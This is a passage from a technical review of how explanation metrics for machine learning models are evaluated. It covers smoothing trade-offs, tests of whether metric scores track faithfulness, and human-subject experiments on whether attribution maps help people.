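| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
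| Handwritten digits, integrated gradients | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| ImageNet photographs, gradient times input | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation times input | 1.09, 0.41 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Smoothing improved both measures in every row except the last, where infidelity did not change at the printed precision, although Yeh and colleagues write that both improved for every method and dataset. The improvement on digits is large, and sensitivity fell on ImageNet with no visible increase in infidelity. They also varied the smoothing radius on digits from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Moderate smoothing can therefore improve both measures, but sensitivity alone is not enough to decide when to stop increasing the radius.

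### When smoothing has a cost

Later papers report that smoothing can reduce faithfulness, partly because they define faithfulness differently. When faithfulness means matching the gradient, smoothing cannot improve it. Tadesse and colleagues used this definition to test SmoothGrad on simple functions, including sums of cubes, exponentials and sines. On the cubic function, more noise reduced faithfulness without improving the maps' robustness, and on the exponential function it could reduce both.

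These results follow from averaging the gradient exactly over normal noise with standard deviation δ. The table shows the score of a single feature.

| Term in the function | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Effect when δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | Every score rises by 3 |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ × e^(δ²/2) | Every score grows by 65% |
| sin x | cos x | cos x × e^(−δ²/2) | Every score shrinks by 39% |

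On the cubic function, smoothing adds the same constant to every map, so the differences between maps don't change. On the exponential function, the differences grow because the scores do. On the sine function, smoothing makes the maps more robust and less faithful, which is the expected trade-off, but only because the scores shrink. If the maps were scaled to length 1, the exponential and sine maps would be exactly as robust as before smoothing. Smoothing is more useful at a sharp threshold, such as the one in the tax example.

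In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations without modification. They also prove that smoothing other models by combining them with a kernel makes the explanations strictly more robust, but may make them less faithful. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness is equivalent to matching the gradient in one common setting. In that setting, smoothing could not have improved faithfulness by this measure.

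An experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports the idea that robust models help. They compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained on images altered to cause mistakes (adversarial training). The gradient's sensitivity was 2.32 for the ordinary network and 0.21 for the robust one, and its infidelity was 2.42 and 0.36 respectively. The difference in infidelity is harder to interpret because infidelity is in squared units of output. If the robust network's output changes less when the input changes, its infidelity will be lower even if the maps are no better.

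The trade-off between robustness and low infidelity also varies between ordinary networks. Decker and colleagues combined attribution maps from several methods, choosing the weights for either robustness or low infidelity. For the image classifier VGG16, average sensitivity was 0.424 with the weights chosen for robustness and 52% higher, at 0.644, with those chosen for low infidelity. For ResNet18, it rose by 15%, from 0.410 to 0.471.

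In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) link this trade-off to the sharp corners of ReLU units. They measure how grainy a map is by its expected frequency, which is high when neighbouring pixels have very different scores. The explanation gap is the difference in expected frequency between a map and the plain gradient, so the gradient's own gap is zero. The values below are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

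| Network | Graininess of the gradient | Graininess of SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, smooth version of ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The plain gradient of the network with smooth units was less grainy than the SmoothGrad maps of the ReLU network, so there was little grain left for smoothing to remove. The vision transformer also uses a smooth activation function, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found that its architecture mattered more.

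The gap is a weak measure of faithfulness because it compares how grainy two maps are, not where their high scores lie. A mirror image of the gradient map would have a gap of zero, even though its high scores would be on the wrong side of the picture. Graininess within one map is also different from continuity. Still, the comparison between the two convolutional networks suggests that much of the loss of faithfulness from smoothing is due to the model. Using smooth units requires training a new network, so it does not help someone who has to explain an existing one.

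## Evidence on whether the scores track faithfulness

Smoothing a map can make it more faithful by one definition and less faithful by another, so a metric's own scores cannot show that it measures faithfulness. Testing a metric (meta-evaluation) requires some other indication of the right answer. Researchers have used functions with a known formula, models simple enough to read, features they inserted themselves, and agreement between metrics. Most of this work concerns monotonicity, closely related metrics or continuity. None of the studies below tests feature mutual information, so the Avila Bible experiment remains the main evidence on it.

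### Known functions

XAI-Bench, the library with the graded version of monotonicity, also provides a way to check such scores. Liu and colleagues train a model on synthetic data, using a function they chose to generate the labels. Because they know the distribution of the features, they can calculate the model's exact Shapley values. One of the library's metrics, GT-Shapley, is the correlation between an explanation's attributions and these values. *IG2* (2024), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, uses both GT-Shapley and monotonicity to assess explanations of a small neural network trained on synthetic data.

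If Shapley values are the right answer, explanations that score well on GT-Shapley should also score well on monotonicity. Park's six-variable function shows how much this depends on the assumption about Shapley values. The correlations below were calculated for this report and do not come from XAI-Bench. The calculation treats the inputs as independent and averages each missing input over the range from 0 to 1.

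| | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity (rank correlation) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Correlation with exact Shapley values | −0.46 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| The same, ignoring signs | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Comparing the three methods with signed Shapley values ranks them in the opposite order from monotonicity, but comparing absolute values gives the same order as monotonicity. At the test point, the input x₀ is 0.24, below its average of 0.5. This lowers the output relative to an average input, so the Shapley value of x₀ is −0.50. Its gradient is 1.37 because increasing x₀ would raise the output. Both values are correct, but they measure different effects. Monotonicity ignores signs, so it also gives the exact Shapley values a good score (0.94).

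A model can also have more than one set of exact Shapley values. For the model that reads a person's height in centimetres and ignores the column in inches, treating the columns as independent gives all the credit to the centimetres. Taking the correlation into account splits the credit equally, because either column reveals the height. Liu and colleagues recommend the first version for explaining why a model denied a loan.

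*OpenXAI* (2022), a later benchmark, reports the criticism that models trained on XAI-Bench's synthetic data may not follow the ground-truth explanations. A network can predict the labels well using a different rule from the one that generated them. This is a serious problem if the ground-truth explanations come from the generating rule, but much less of one if they are Shapley values computed from the trained model, as Liu and colleagues' definitions imply.

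### A decision tree and random maps

A decision tree's prediction can be explained by the path that led to it, which anyone can follow. In *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used a decision tree to test average and maximum sensitivity, the continuity measures from Yeh and colleagues. They trained the tree on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles, with a target value that depended on the shapes in each image. To explain a prediction, they scored each pixel on the path by how much its splits changed the purity of the nodes. In a second test, they replaced the explanation with Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the prediction with a random number between 0 and 1.

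| Explanation | Value they expected | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree's own path | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that both measures fail to detect random explanations and are therefore unreliable. But the second row does not fit their printed formulas, which use the length of the difference between two maps. For independent noise maps with d pixels, that length is about √(2d), or 141 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Even single-pixel maps would give an average of about 1.1. To get 0.010, either the maps were not independent or the program divided by something missing from the formulas, and the paper describes neither.

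The spread of the results suggests that the calculation probably divided the difference between the maps by something that varies between images. The reported standard deviation is 0.003, almost a third of the average, whereas the length of the difference between two noise maps of 10,000 pixels would vary by less than 1%. The divisor may be the length of the image itself, treated as a vector of pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 255 with a root mean square of 140, dividing by the image's length gives √2/140, or 0.010, for any number of pixels.

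This is a guess, but if it is right, 0.010 is exactly what independent noise should score. The tree's result would also mean little, because the same division would turn a change of 1 in its map into about 0.00007 for a 100 by 100 pixel image, which rounds to 0.000.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to a rule that counts only altered images with a similar prediction. However, their formulas limit the distance between the images, not between the predictions. Even if the rule were applied, it would not make the noise maps more alike, because the noise is unrelated to the predictions. The expected value of 1 is also arbitrary, since the measure as printed has no upper limit.

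The first test would be weak even without these problems. A tree's correct explanation stays the same until a pixel crosses a threshold, and then it can change abruptly. Zero is the right score only if none of the altered images crosses a threshold that changes the correct explanation. The experiment therefore does not establish that sensitivity fails to detect random explanations, although the earlier example of a program that resets its random seed shows that this can happen.

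### Features inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with the effects of changing features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translated the model's internal activations into 32,768 features, few of which were active at once. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed attributions for both. They then strengthened each of 116 features in turn and measured how much GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

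Xie and Al-Moubayed's importance score is the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute changes. It is close to the rank-correlation version of monotonicity, but it changes each feature by a set amount instead of sampling its possible values, and it uses averages over many reviews. For the neural classifier, SHAP scored 0.279, integrated gradients 0.278 and a form of input times gradient 0.197, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The three methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

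The conclusion is sensible, since methods with similar formulas can share the same mistakes. But the low scores do not show that the attributions were unfaithful. The attributions describe the classifier, while the measured effects come from GPT-2, which may use the features differently. For the linear classifier, all three methods give the exact Shapley values, and these still scored only 0.256.

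Averaging the attributions is also a problem because they should nearly cancel. For the linear classifier, a feature's attribution in one review is its weight times the difference between its value there and its average over 100 background reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed average these signed attributions over 2,000 other reviews from the same collection, which should leave mostly sampling error with an almost random sign. This may be why the averaged attributions did not predict the direction of the effects (correlation −0.054), although the classifier's weights alone did so moderately well (0.410).

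They also compared each review's own SHAP values with the averaged ones on 100 reviews, this time switching features off. With the linear classifier, the importance scores were 0.41 for the review's own values and −0.27 for the averages. However, many features were already inactive in the review, so switching them off had no effect. Among active features only, the scores were 0.20 and 0.29, and with the neural classifier they were 0.08 and 0.37. The unused inputs in Park's function inflated monotonicity in much the same way. A tester who finds a high rank correlation should recalculate it without the features that have no effect.

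Xie and Al-Moubayed built a test with a known answer by editing sentences. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. A good method should give higher scores to the features whose activation changed than to randomly chosen others. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an insertion but 52% of the time after a deletion, which is barely better than guessing. They suggest the deletion result is weaker because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

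This answer key identifies the features that changed, which are not necessarily the ones that influenced the output. GPT-2's preference between the two words also moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to validate a metric only by adding things to the input, since the same attributions may do far worse when something is missing.

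### Consistency as a substitute for the truth

When the correct attributions are unknown, researchers can check whether a metric gives consistent results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their checks from psychological testing. In their analogy, the attribution methods are a set of tests, the metric supplies the marks, and each image is a different examiner. They used a network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which ignores the network.

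One metric was a deletion test. The other, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, is the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop in output when that pixel alone is replaced. It resembles the rank correlation that Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed a year later, but it keeps the signs and uses the scores rather than their ranks. To save computation, Tomsett and colleagues calculated it from 100 randomly chosen pixels, the same ones in every image.

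They made three checks:

- whether a metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order for every image, measured by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement
- whether images that score high with one attribution method also score high with the others
- whether different metrics agree about the maps from one method

They found that metrics could be unreliable on individual maps, that details of the calculation could change the results significantly, and that the metrics measured different notions of fidelity. A metric might therefore favour one method on average over thousands of images and still be a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image.

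*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses the first two checks. In MetaQuantus (2023), Hedström and colleagues turned conditions that a good metric should meet into numerical scores. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Hedström's team applied MetaQuantus to ten metrics, including maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate, but reached no clear conclusion about those two.

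Tomsett and colleagues argue that a metric must be reliable to be valid. This is true of repeated measurements of the same map, but it need not hold across maps of different images. If the gradient is more faithful on some images and integrated gradients on others, a valid metric will rank them differently from image to image. The second check has a similar flaw, because a method whose explanations were always perfect would get the top score on every image, so its scores could not rise and fall with those of a worse method. Consistency is also not enough to make a metric valid, since a metric that always preferred the map with the largest attribution scores could be perfectly consistent without measuring faithfulness.

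In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues applied similar checks to eight metrics for evaluating attributions of a model's uncertainty. The table compares their continuity measure, relative input stability, with feature flipping, a deletion test that tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. The first two columns show average rank correlations, and the last shows the standard deviation divided by the mean.

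| Metric and data | Ranking of methods, compared across inputs | Ranking of inputs, compared across methods | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability, wine | 0.14 | 0.07 | 8.9 |
| Relative input stability, handwritten digits | 0.28 | 0.40 | 21.6 |
| Feature flipping, wine | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| Feature flipping, handwritten digits | 0.26 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

Relative input stability did badly on both datasets, as one would expect from a measure that a few extreme cases dominate. Feature flipping was very consistent on the wine data and very inconsistent on the digits, so a metric that passes these checks on one dataset may fail them on another.

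They also predicted that a good metric would give LIME and a sampled version of SHAP worse scores than the other three methods on the wine data, because their way of calculating uncertainty attributions is valid only for attribution methods that do not rely on random sampling. Feature flipping did so by a small margin. Relative input stability, a continuity measure, ranked LIME last but SHAP first. A continuity measure does not have to track faithfulness, but this result shows that it would be misleading as a substitute for a faithfulness measure.

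### Thirty-two tables

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026). They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 32 datasets. They then explained up to five predictions per class with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces each feature with its average and records the change in output. They did this separately for cases that all three models classified correctly and cases that all three got wrong.

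They used two faithfulness metrics and did not test monotonicity. Faithfulness estimate compares attributions with the effects of altering features, like the second metric in Tomsett and colleagues' study. Selectivity is the deletion test. The averages below are for correctly classified cases and models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 70% and 75%, the group with the most explanations.

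| | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |

Feature ablation's very high faithfulness estimate is expected because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, the method and the metric use similar alterations. Partial dependence did well on monotonicity in Visani and colleagues' experiments for the same reason, but its advantage nearly disappeared on selectivity.

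The two faithfulness metrics also tend to disagree about the other two methods, Kernel SHAP and LIME. Pereira and colleagues report averages for 20 groups, made by splitting each of ten F1 score ranges into correct and wrong predictions. Kernel SHAP had the better faithfulness estimate in 19 groups, but LIME had the better selectivity in 14. The differences in selectivity are tiny, at most about 0.03, so this is weak evidence for LIME. Still, Kernel SHAP's clear advantage in faithfulness estimate does not predict how it compares in selectivity. This can happen because the deletion test uses only the order of the features and removes them together.

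LIME was less sensitive than Kernel SHAP in all 20 groups, so continuity and the faithfulness estimate favoured opposite methods in almost every group. Some of the difference in sensitivity probably comes from the settings. Kernel SHAP used only 200 samples per explanation for datasets that averaged 93 features, so two explanations of the same input could differ considerably by chance. LIME used ridge regression, which shrinks attributions towards zero and can lower sensitivity by itself. The comparison therefore shows that the two measures conflict in practice, but not that Kernel SHAP's explanations are inherently unstable.

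### Disagreement without error

Researchers interpret such conflicts differently. Schiller and colleagues used two metrics for conveyance, their term for whether the sources of a model's uncertainty show up in the attributions. One makes a feature's value extreme and checks whether the feature rises in the ranking. The other compares the attributions with a theoretical approximation. On the wine data, the correlations between the two metrics all fell within −0.11 to 0.09. Tomsett and colleagues would count such weak correlations against the metrics, but Schiller and colleagues consider the two complementary.

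Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, defend the second view in general. They argue that existing metrics differ because people share an idea of faithfulness that is too incomplete to determine a formula, so each metric fills the gaps differently. They think this explains the differences better than the two alternatives they consider, which are that people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is and that the metrics are imperfect ways of measuring the same fixed quantity.

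Their argument assumes that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy and that only a definite claim can be accurate. An attribution does not specify which claim it makes. Scores of 3 and 1 for two features might predict how much the output changes when each feature changes, or they might only mean that the first feature matters more. If a person uses the scores to select the top feature, the claim might be that the prediction depends on that feature or that the feature is enough to support the prediction. The same explanation can be right under one reading and wrong under another.

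Shanklin and colleagues make the choices behind a metric explicit by describing it with three components: which altered inputs it compares with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form, including infidelity and several deletion tests. They also prove that infidelity and two of the others can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

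The eight do not include monotonicity, continuity or feature mutual information, but the scheme helps to distinguish these three. Monotonicity fits the scheme fairly easily, because it alters the input one feature at a time and combines the results with a rank correlation. Continuity does not fit, because it compares one explanation with another, whereas Shanklin and colleagues require a comparison with the model's output. Feature mutual information does not fit either, because it does not use the model's output. On this account, only monotonicity tests faithfulness, so a conflict between it and the other two is not a disagreement about faithfulness.

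### Which reasons to give a rejected applicant

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to these notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed citing the features with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

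| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for her use of credit was a clerical error, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Monotonicity would detect this misranking, because the Shapley values score −0.78 when the unknown factor always takes the approved applicant's value.

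But single-factor effects are not the right standard for every notice. Shanklin and colleagues point out that when either of two bad factors alone is enough for a penalty, as with the missed mortgage and card payments in the earlier risk score, the single-factor effect of each is zero.

They conclude that the purpose of the notices supports comparing the applicant with someone who was only just approved, but does not determine how to divide credit among factors that interact. Their framework therefore makes the choice of metric explicit, but does not always determine which metric the lender should use.

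### Telling the two explanations apart

Shanklin and colleagues reject measurement error as the main reason for the disagreement, partly because they can reproduce each metric's ranking exactly, which suggests to them that the metrics define different quantities. This doesn't rule out measurement error as the main reason, because two arithmetic exams also define two different scores exactly, yet both may be imperfect measures of the same skill. Their proof establishes that opposite rankings are possible, but not that they account for most of the disagreement in published experiments.

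A tester can separate the two explanations by repeating the measurement with the same metric, settings and input. Any variation between runs is error. Kernel SHAP's scores from 200 samples, for example, would probably vary, and so would a monotonicity score based on ten random values per feature. If repeated measurements agree but two metrics still rank the attributions differently, the difference comes from what the metrics measure. The reversal on Park's function is such a difference, because the calculation involves no sampling and only the treatment of signs changes.

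Some explanations are wrong under any definition of faithfulness. For example, if a feature never affects a model's output, an explanation that presents the model as relying on that feature is wrong whichever comparison is used. A metric that rewards such an explanation is flawed, even if faithfulness is not fully defined.

It is harder to say whether the colour that replaces a deleted pixel is part of the question or part of the measurement, and Shanklin and colleagues leave this open for such choices. Tomsett and colleagues tried both the average colour and random colours. Both are imperfect ways to find out how the model would respond without the pixel's information, so if that is the question, a difference between their results is measurement error. But if the aim is to compare the prediction with the one for an average pixel, only the average colour is suitable.

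## Evidence on whether the scores track usefulness to people

A faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it, so usefulness has to be tested separately. Researchers usually do this by giving people a task and comparing their performance with and without the explanation. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on new inputs. In other experiments, they decide whether the model's answer is right, or make their own judgement with the model's help. These tasks differ in how much they depend on understanding the model. Someone can catch a wrong label by recognising the animal in the photograph, but needs some idea of how the model works to predict its mistakes.

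The performance experiments described below used other metrics or altered the explanations in known ways. None used monotonicity, continuity or feature mutual information, so any conclusion about these three measures is indirect.

### Why experiments need a placebo

An explanation can change people's performance even if they learn nothing from it, for example by making them pay more attention. To measure this effect, researchers give some participants a placebo, which looks like a real explanation but contains no information about the model.

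Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran such an experiment with 796 participants. In each of ten trials, a participant saw bar charts of feature importances for two models that predict Airbnb listing prices, and picked the model they expected to be more accurate. Both models were tested on New York listings, but one had been trained on Los Angeles listings and was less accurate. The importances came from SHAP, linear models (ridge or lasso regression) or a random number generator. The table shows how often participants picked the better model.

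| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Guessing should be right half of the time. With 27 features, people did almost 20 percentage points better than that with SHAP and 10 points better with random numbers. SHAP's advantage over random numbers was about 9 points with 27 features and 3 points with 19. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who could not interpret the charts picked the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. Doing so gives the right answer in six of the ten examples with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, which closely matches the results for random numbers.

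The two linear models served as their own explanations, so the explanations could not misrepresent them. Yet over both sets of features, people were right 50.9% of the time with ridge and 54.2% with lasso, compared with 54.8% with random numbers. Knowing what a model relied on was apparently not enough, because people also had to judge whether those features should matter in New York. The comparison is not exact, since each group judged different models.

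### Making explanations worse on purpose

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested more directly whether faithfulness matters to people by varying it while keeping the model the same. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, and most saw a neural network's guess first. Some also saw a map from integrated gradients, which tended to highlight the eyes and the lines of the face. Others saw a map from a second network, which had learned to use the brightness of the background, or a random map that avoided the face. The network's guesses were the same in all these groups.

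| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and the network's own map | 8.0 |
| Guess and the other network's map | 8.5 |
| Guess and a random map | 8.7 |

The three maps ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The differences in trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses came to the network's, were not significant either. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and reasonable, people rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 and the network's own maps 5.37.

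The experiment could reliably detect a difference of one year, so it might have missed a smaller benefit. A map is also unlikely to help with this task, because knowing that the network relied on someone's eyes does not tell a participant whether its estimate is too high or too low.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a task in which general knowledge was no help. Their 200 participants saw artificial time series that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, using a particular stretch of each series. A heatmap highlighted part of the series, which overlapped with the stretch the AI had used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 more series, with the heatmap still visible.

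Participants predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but accuracy did not drop further from 70% to 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy a little. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

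This experiment is the clearest evidence that faithfulness can matter to people, because Baer and colleagues assigned participants to groups at random and varied only the overlap. It also suggests that a small difference in faithfulness may make no practical difference. But the overlap is not a metric that someone could compute for a real model, and an overlap of 85% does not correspond to a monotonicity of 0.85.

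### Whether better scores predict better performance

Other experiments compare people's performance with scores that researchers actually use. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. (Neither is the Nguyen who proposed monotonicity.) Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of explanation. One kind, extremal perturbation, marks a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in the label as high as possible. As a control, one group saw maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier.

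| Additional explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did not do significantly better or worse with the two real attribution methods than with the map that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. These results include images that Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool the network. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people with heatmaps did better than people with only the confidence score, even when the heatmaps ignored the classifier.

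They then compared accuracy on individual images with three automatic scores: the pointing game, intersection over union (IoU) and weakly supervised localisation. All three measure whether the map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. The other correlations were all between −0.12 and 0.07.

These low correlations are weak evidence about faithfulness metrics, because the three scores mostly measure plausibility. For example, the faithful map of the copyright tag would score poorly on all three. The analysis also included only images that the network had labelled correctly, so it tested whether well-placed maps made people more willing to accept correct labels, but not whether they helped people catch the network's mistakes.

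Noise must also have lowered the correlations. The published numbers of participants and images imply that only about two people saw each image with each method. If the true acceptance rate averaged 80% and varied between images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, we calculate that even a perfect predictor of that rate would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with the accuracy of two people. This could explain why the correlations were not high, but probably not why most were near zero.

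Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a faithfulness metric. They recruited 1,150 people for a forward simulation experiment with three classifiers. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, the second told apart two families of leaves, and the third often confused two species of fox. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. Hiding the explanations during the test keeps the maps from revealing the classifier's answers, the way the L2X masks did.

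The utility of a method is people's accuracy after training with its maps divided by their accuracy after training without maps. The placebo was a map of visually striking areas that did not depend on the classifier.

| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
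| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant improvements on the huskies and wolves, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Since the placebo never helped much, these improvements probably came from what the maps showed about the classifier.

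Colin and colleagues then compared utility with scores on the deletion test. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and on the first two tasks the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. But each task included only six methods, and a correlation across six points has to be above about 0.81 or below −0.81 to be statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a useless metric from a moderately good one.

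They also measured each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were strongly associated with higher utility for the huskies and wolves, but the result for the leaves was unclear. The association could be specific to the first task. Grad-CAM's coarse maps compress well and are good at marking large areas such as a snowy background, whereas the leaves may differ in small details such as veins and edges.

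A third comparison may explain the failure on the foxes. The highlighted areas looked much alike in the two species, and across the three tasks, the maps were less useful when these areas looked more alike. A map can show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but not which ear shape the classifier associates with each species. If this limitation caused the failure, a more faithful map would not fix it.

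In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) hid all but the highest-scoring pixels of photographs of faces and asked 62 participants whether each person looked happy or angry. The visible share of pixels rose from 5% to 60% in ten steps. Participants did best with pixels chosen by guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the gradient. Biessmann and Refiano also gave the emotion classifier the same test as an automatic metric, but its performance produced no consistent ranking of the methods.

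They conclude that automatic metrics do not represent what matters to people. However, their participants had to recognise an emotion, not understand the classifier, so a method could do well just by leaving the face recognisable. Guided backpropagation may have done this, since its maps depend little on what the model has learned. There is therefore little reason to expect a faithfulness metric to agree with people's rankings in this experiment.

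### What follows for the three measures

Of the metrics in these experiments, the deletion test is the closest to monotonicity, since both depend on the order of the features. But the deletion test's weak relationship with usefulness may not hold for monotonicity. *DocXEval* found that the rank-correlation version of monotonicity was only weakly related to another faithfulness metric, and that a second monotonicity measure was unrelated to the rest. Monotonicity could therefore be a better or a worse guide to usefulness than deletion. Some of the evidence also excludes the attributions most relevant to monotonicity. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful to people.

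For continuity, the most relevant comparison is between the gradient and SmoothGrad, its smoothed version. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, smoothing raised utility from 1.06 to 1.20 on the huskies and wolves and made no difference on the leaves. Utility was lower with smoothing on the foxes, but neither method had a significant effect there. Participants did not compare the maps of two nearly identical images, however, so if smoothing helped them, it probably did so by making each map easier to read.

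The same problem affects research on trust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants gave maps from an ordinary network an average trust rating of 2.02, and maps from an adversarially trained network 3.08. Yeh and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes gradient maps far less sensitive to small changes in the input, so the more stable maps may have been the more trusted ones. However, the participants' complaint that the ordinary maps were "too noisy" was about individual maps, not their stability across inputs.

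In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), experts in learning science trusted two models less when the models' explanations for predictions about the same student differed greatly. Trust stayed constant when the same explanations came from human teaching assistants. This suggests that inconsistency can reduce trust in a model, but the disagreement was between two models. A single model whose explanations change abruptly might affect people differently.

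*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing continuity by asking people how much an explanation had changed after the image was altered. The 24 annotators generally saw less change in heatmaps than in concept-based explanations, even when the alteration was strong and the prediction was wrong. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that laying a heatmap over the picture makes changes less noticeable. A continuity measure might therefore penalise changes that people barely see. The ratings do not show whether the changes people did see made them perform worse.

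*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) argues that people who understand why a local explanation can change sharply may not consider this instability a failure. If instability does lower people's trust in a model, that is an improvement when the model is bad.

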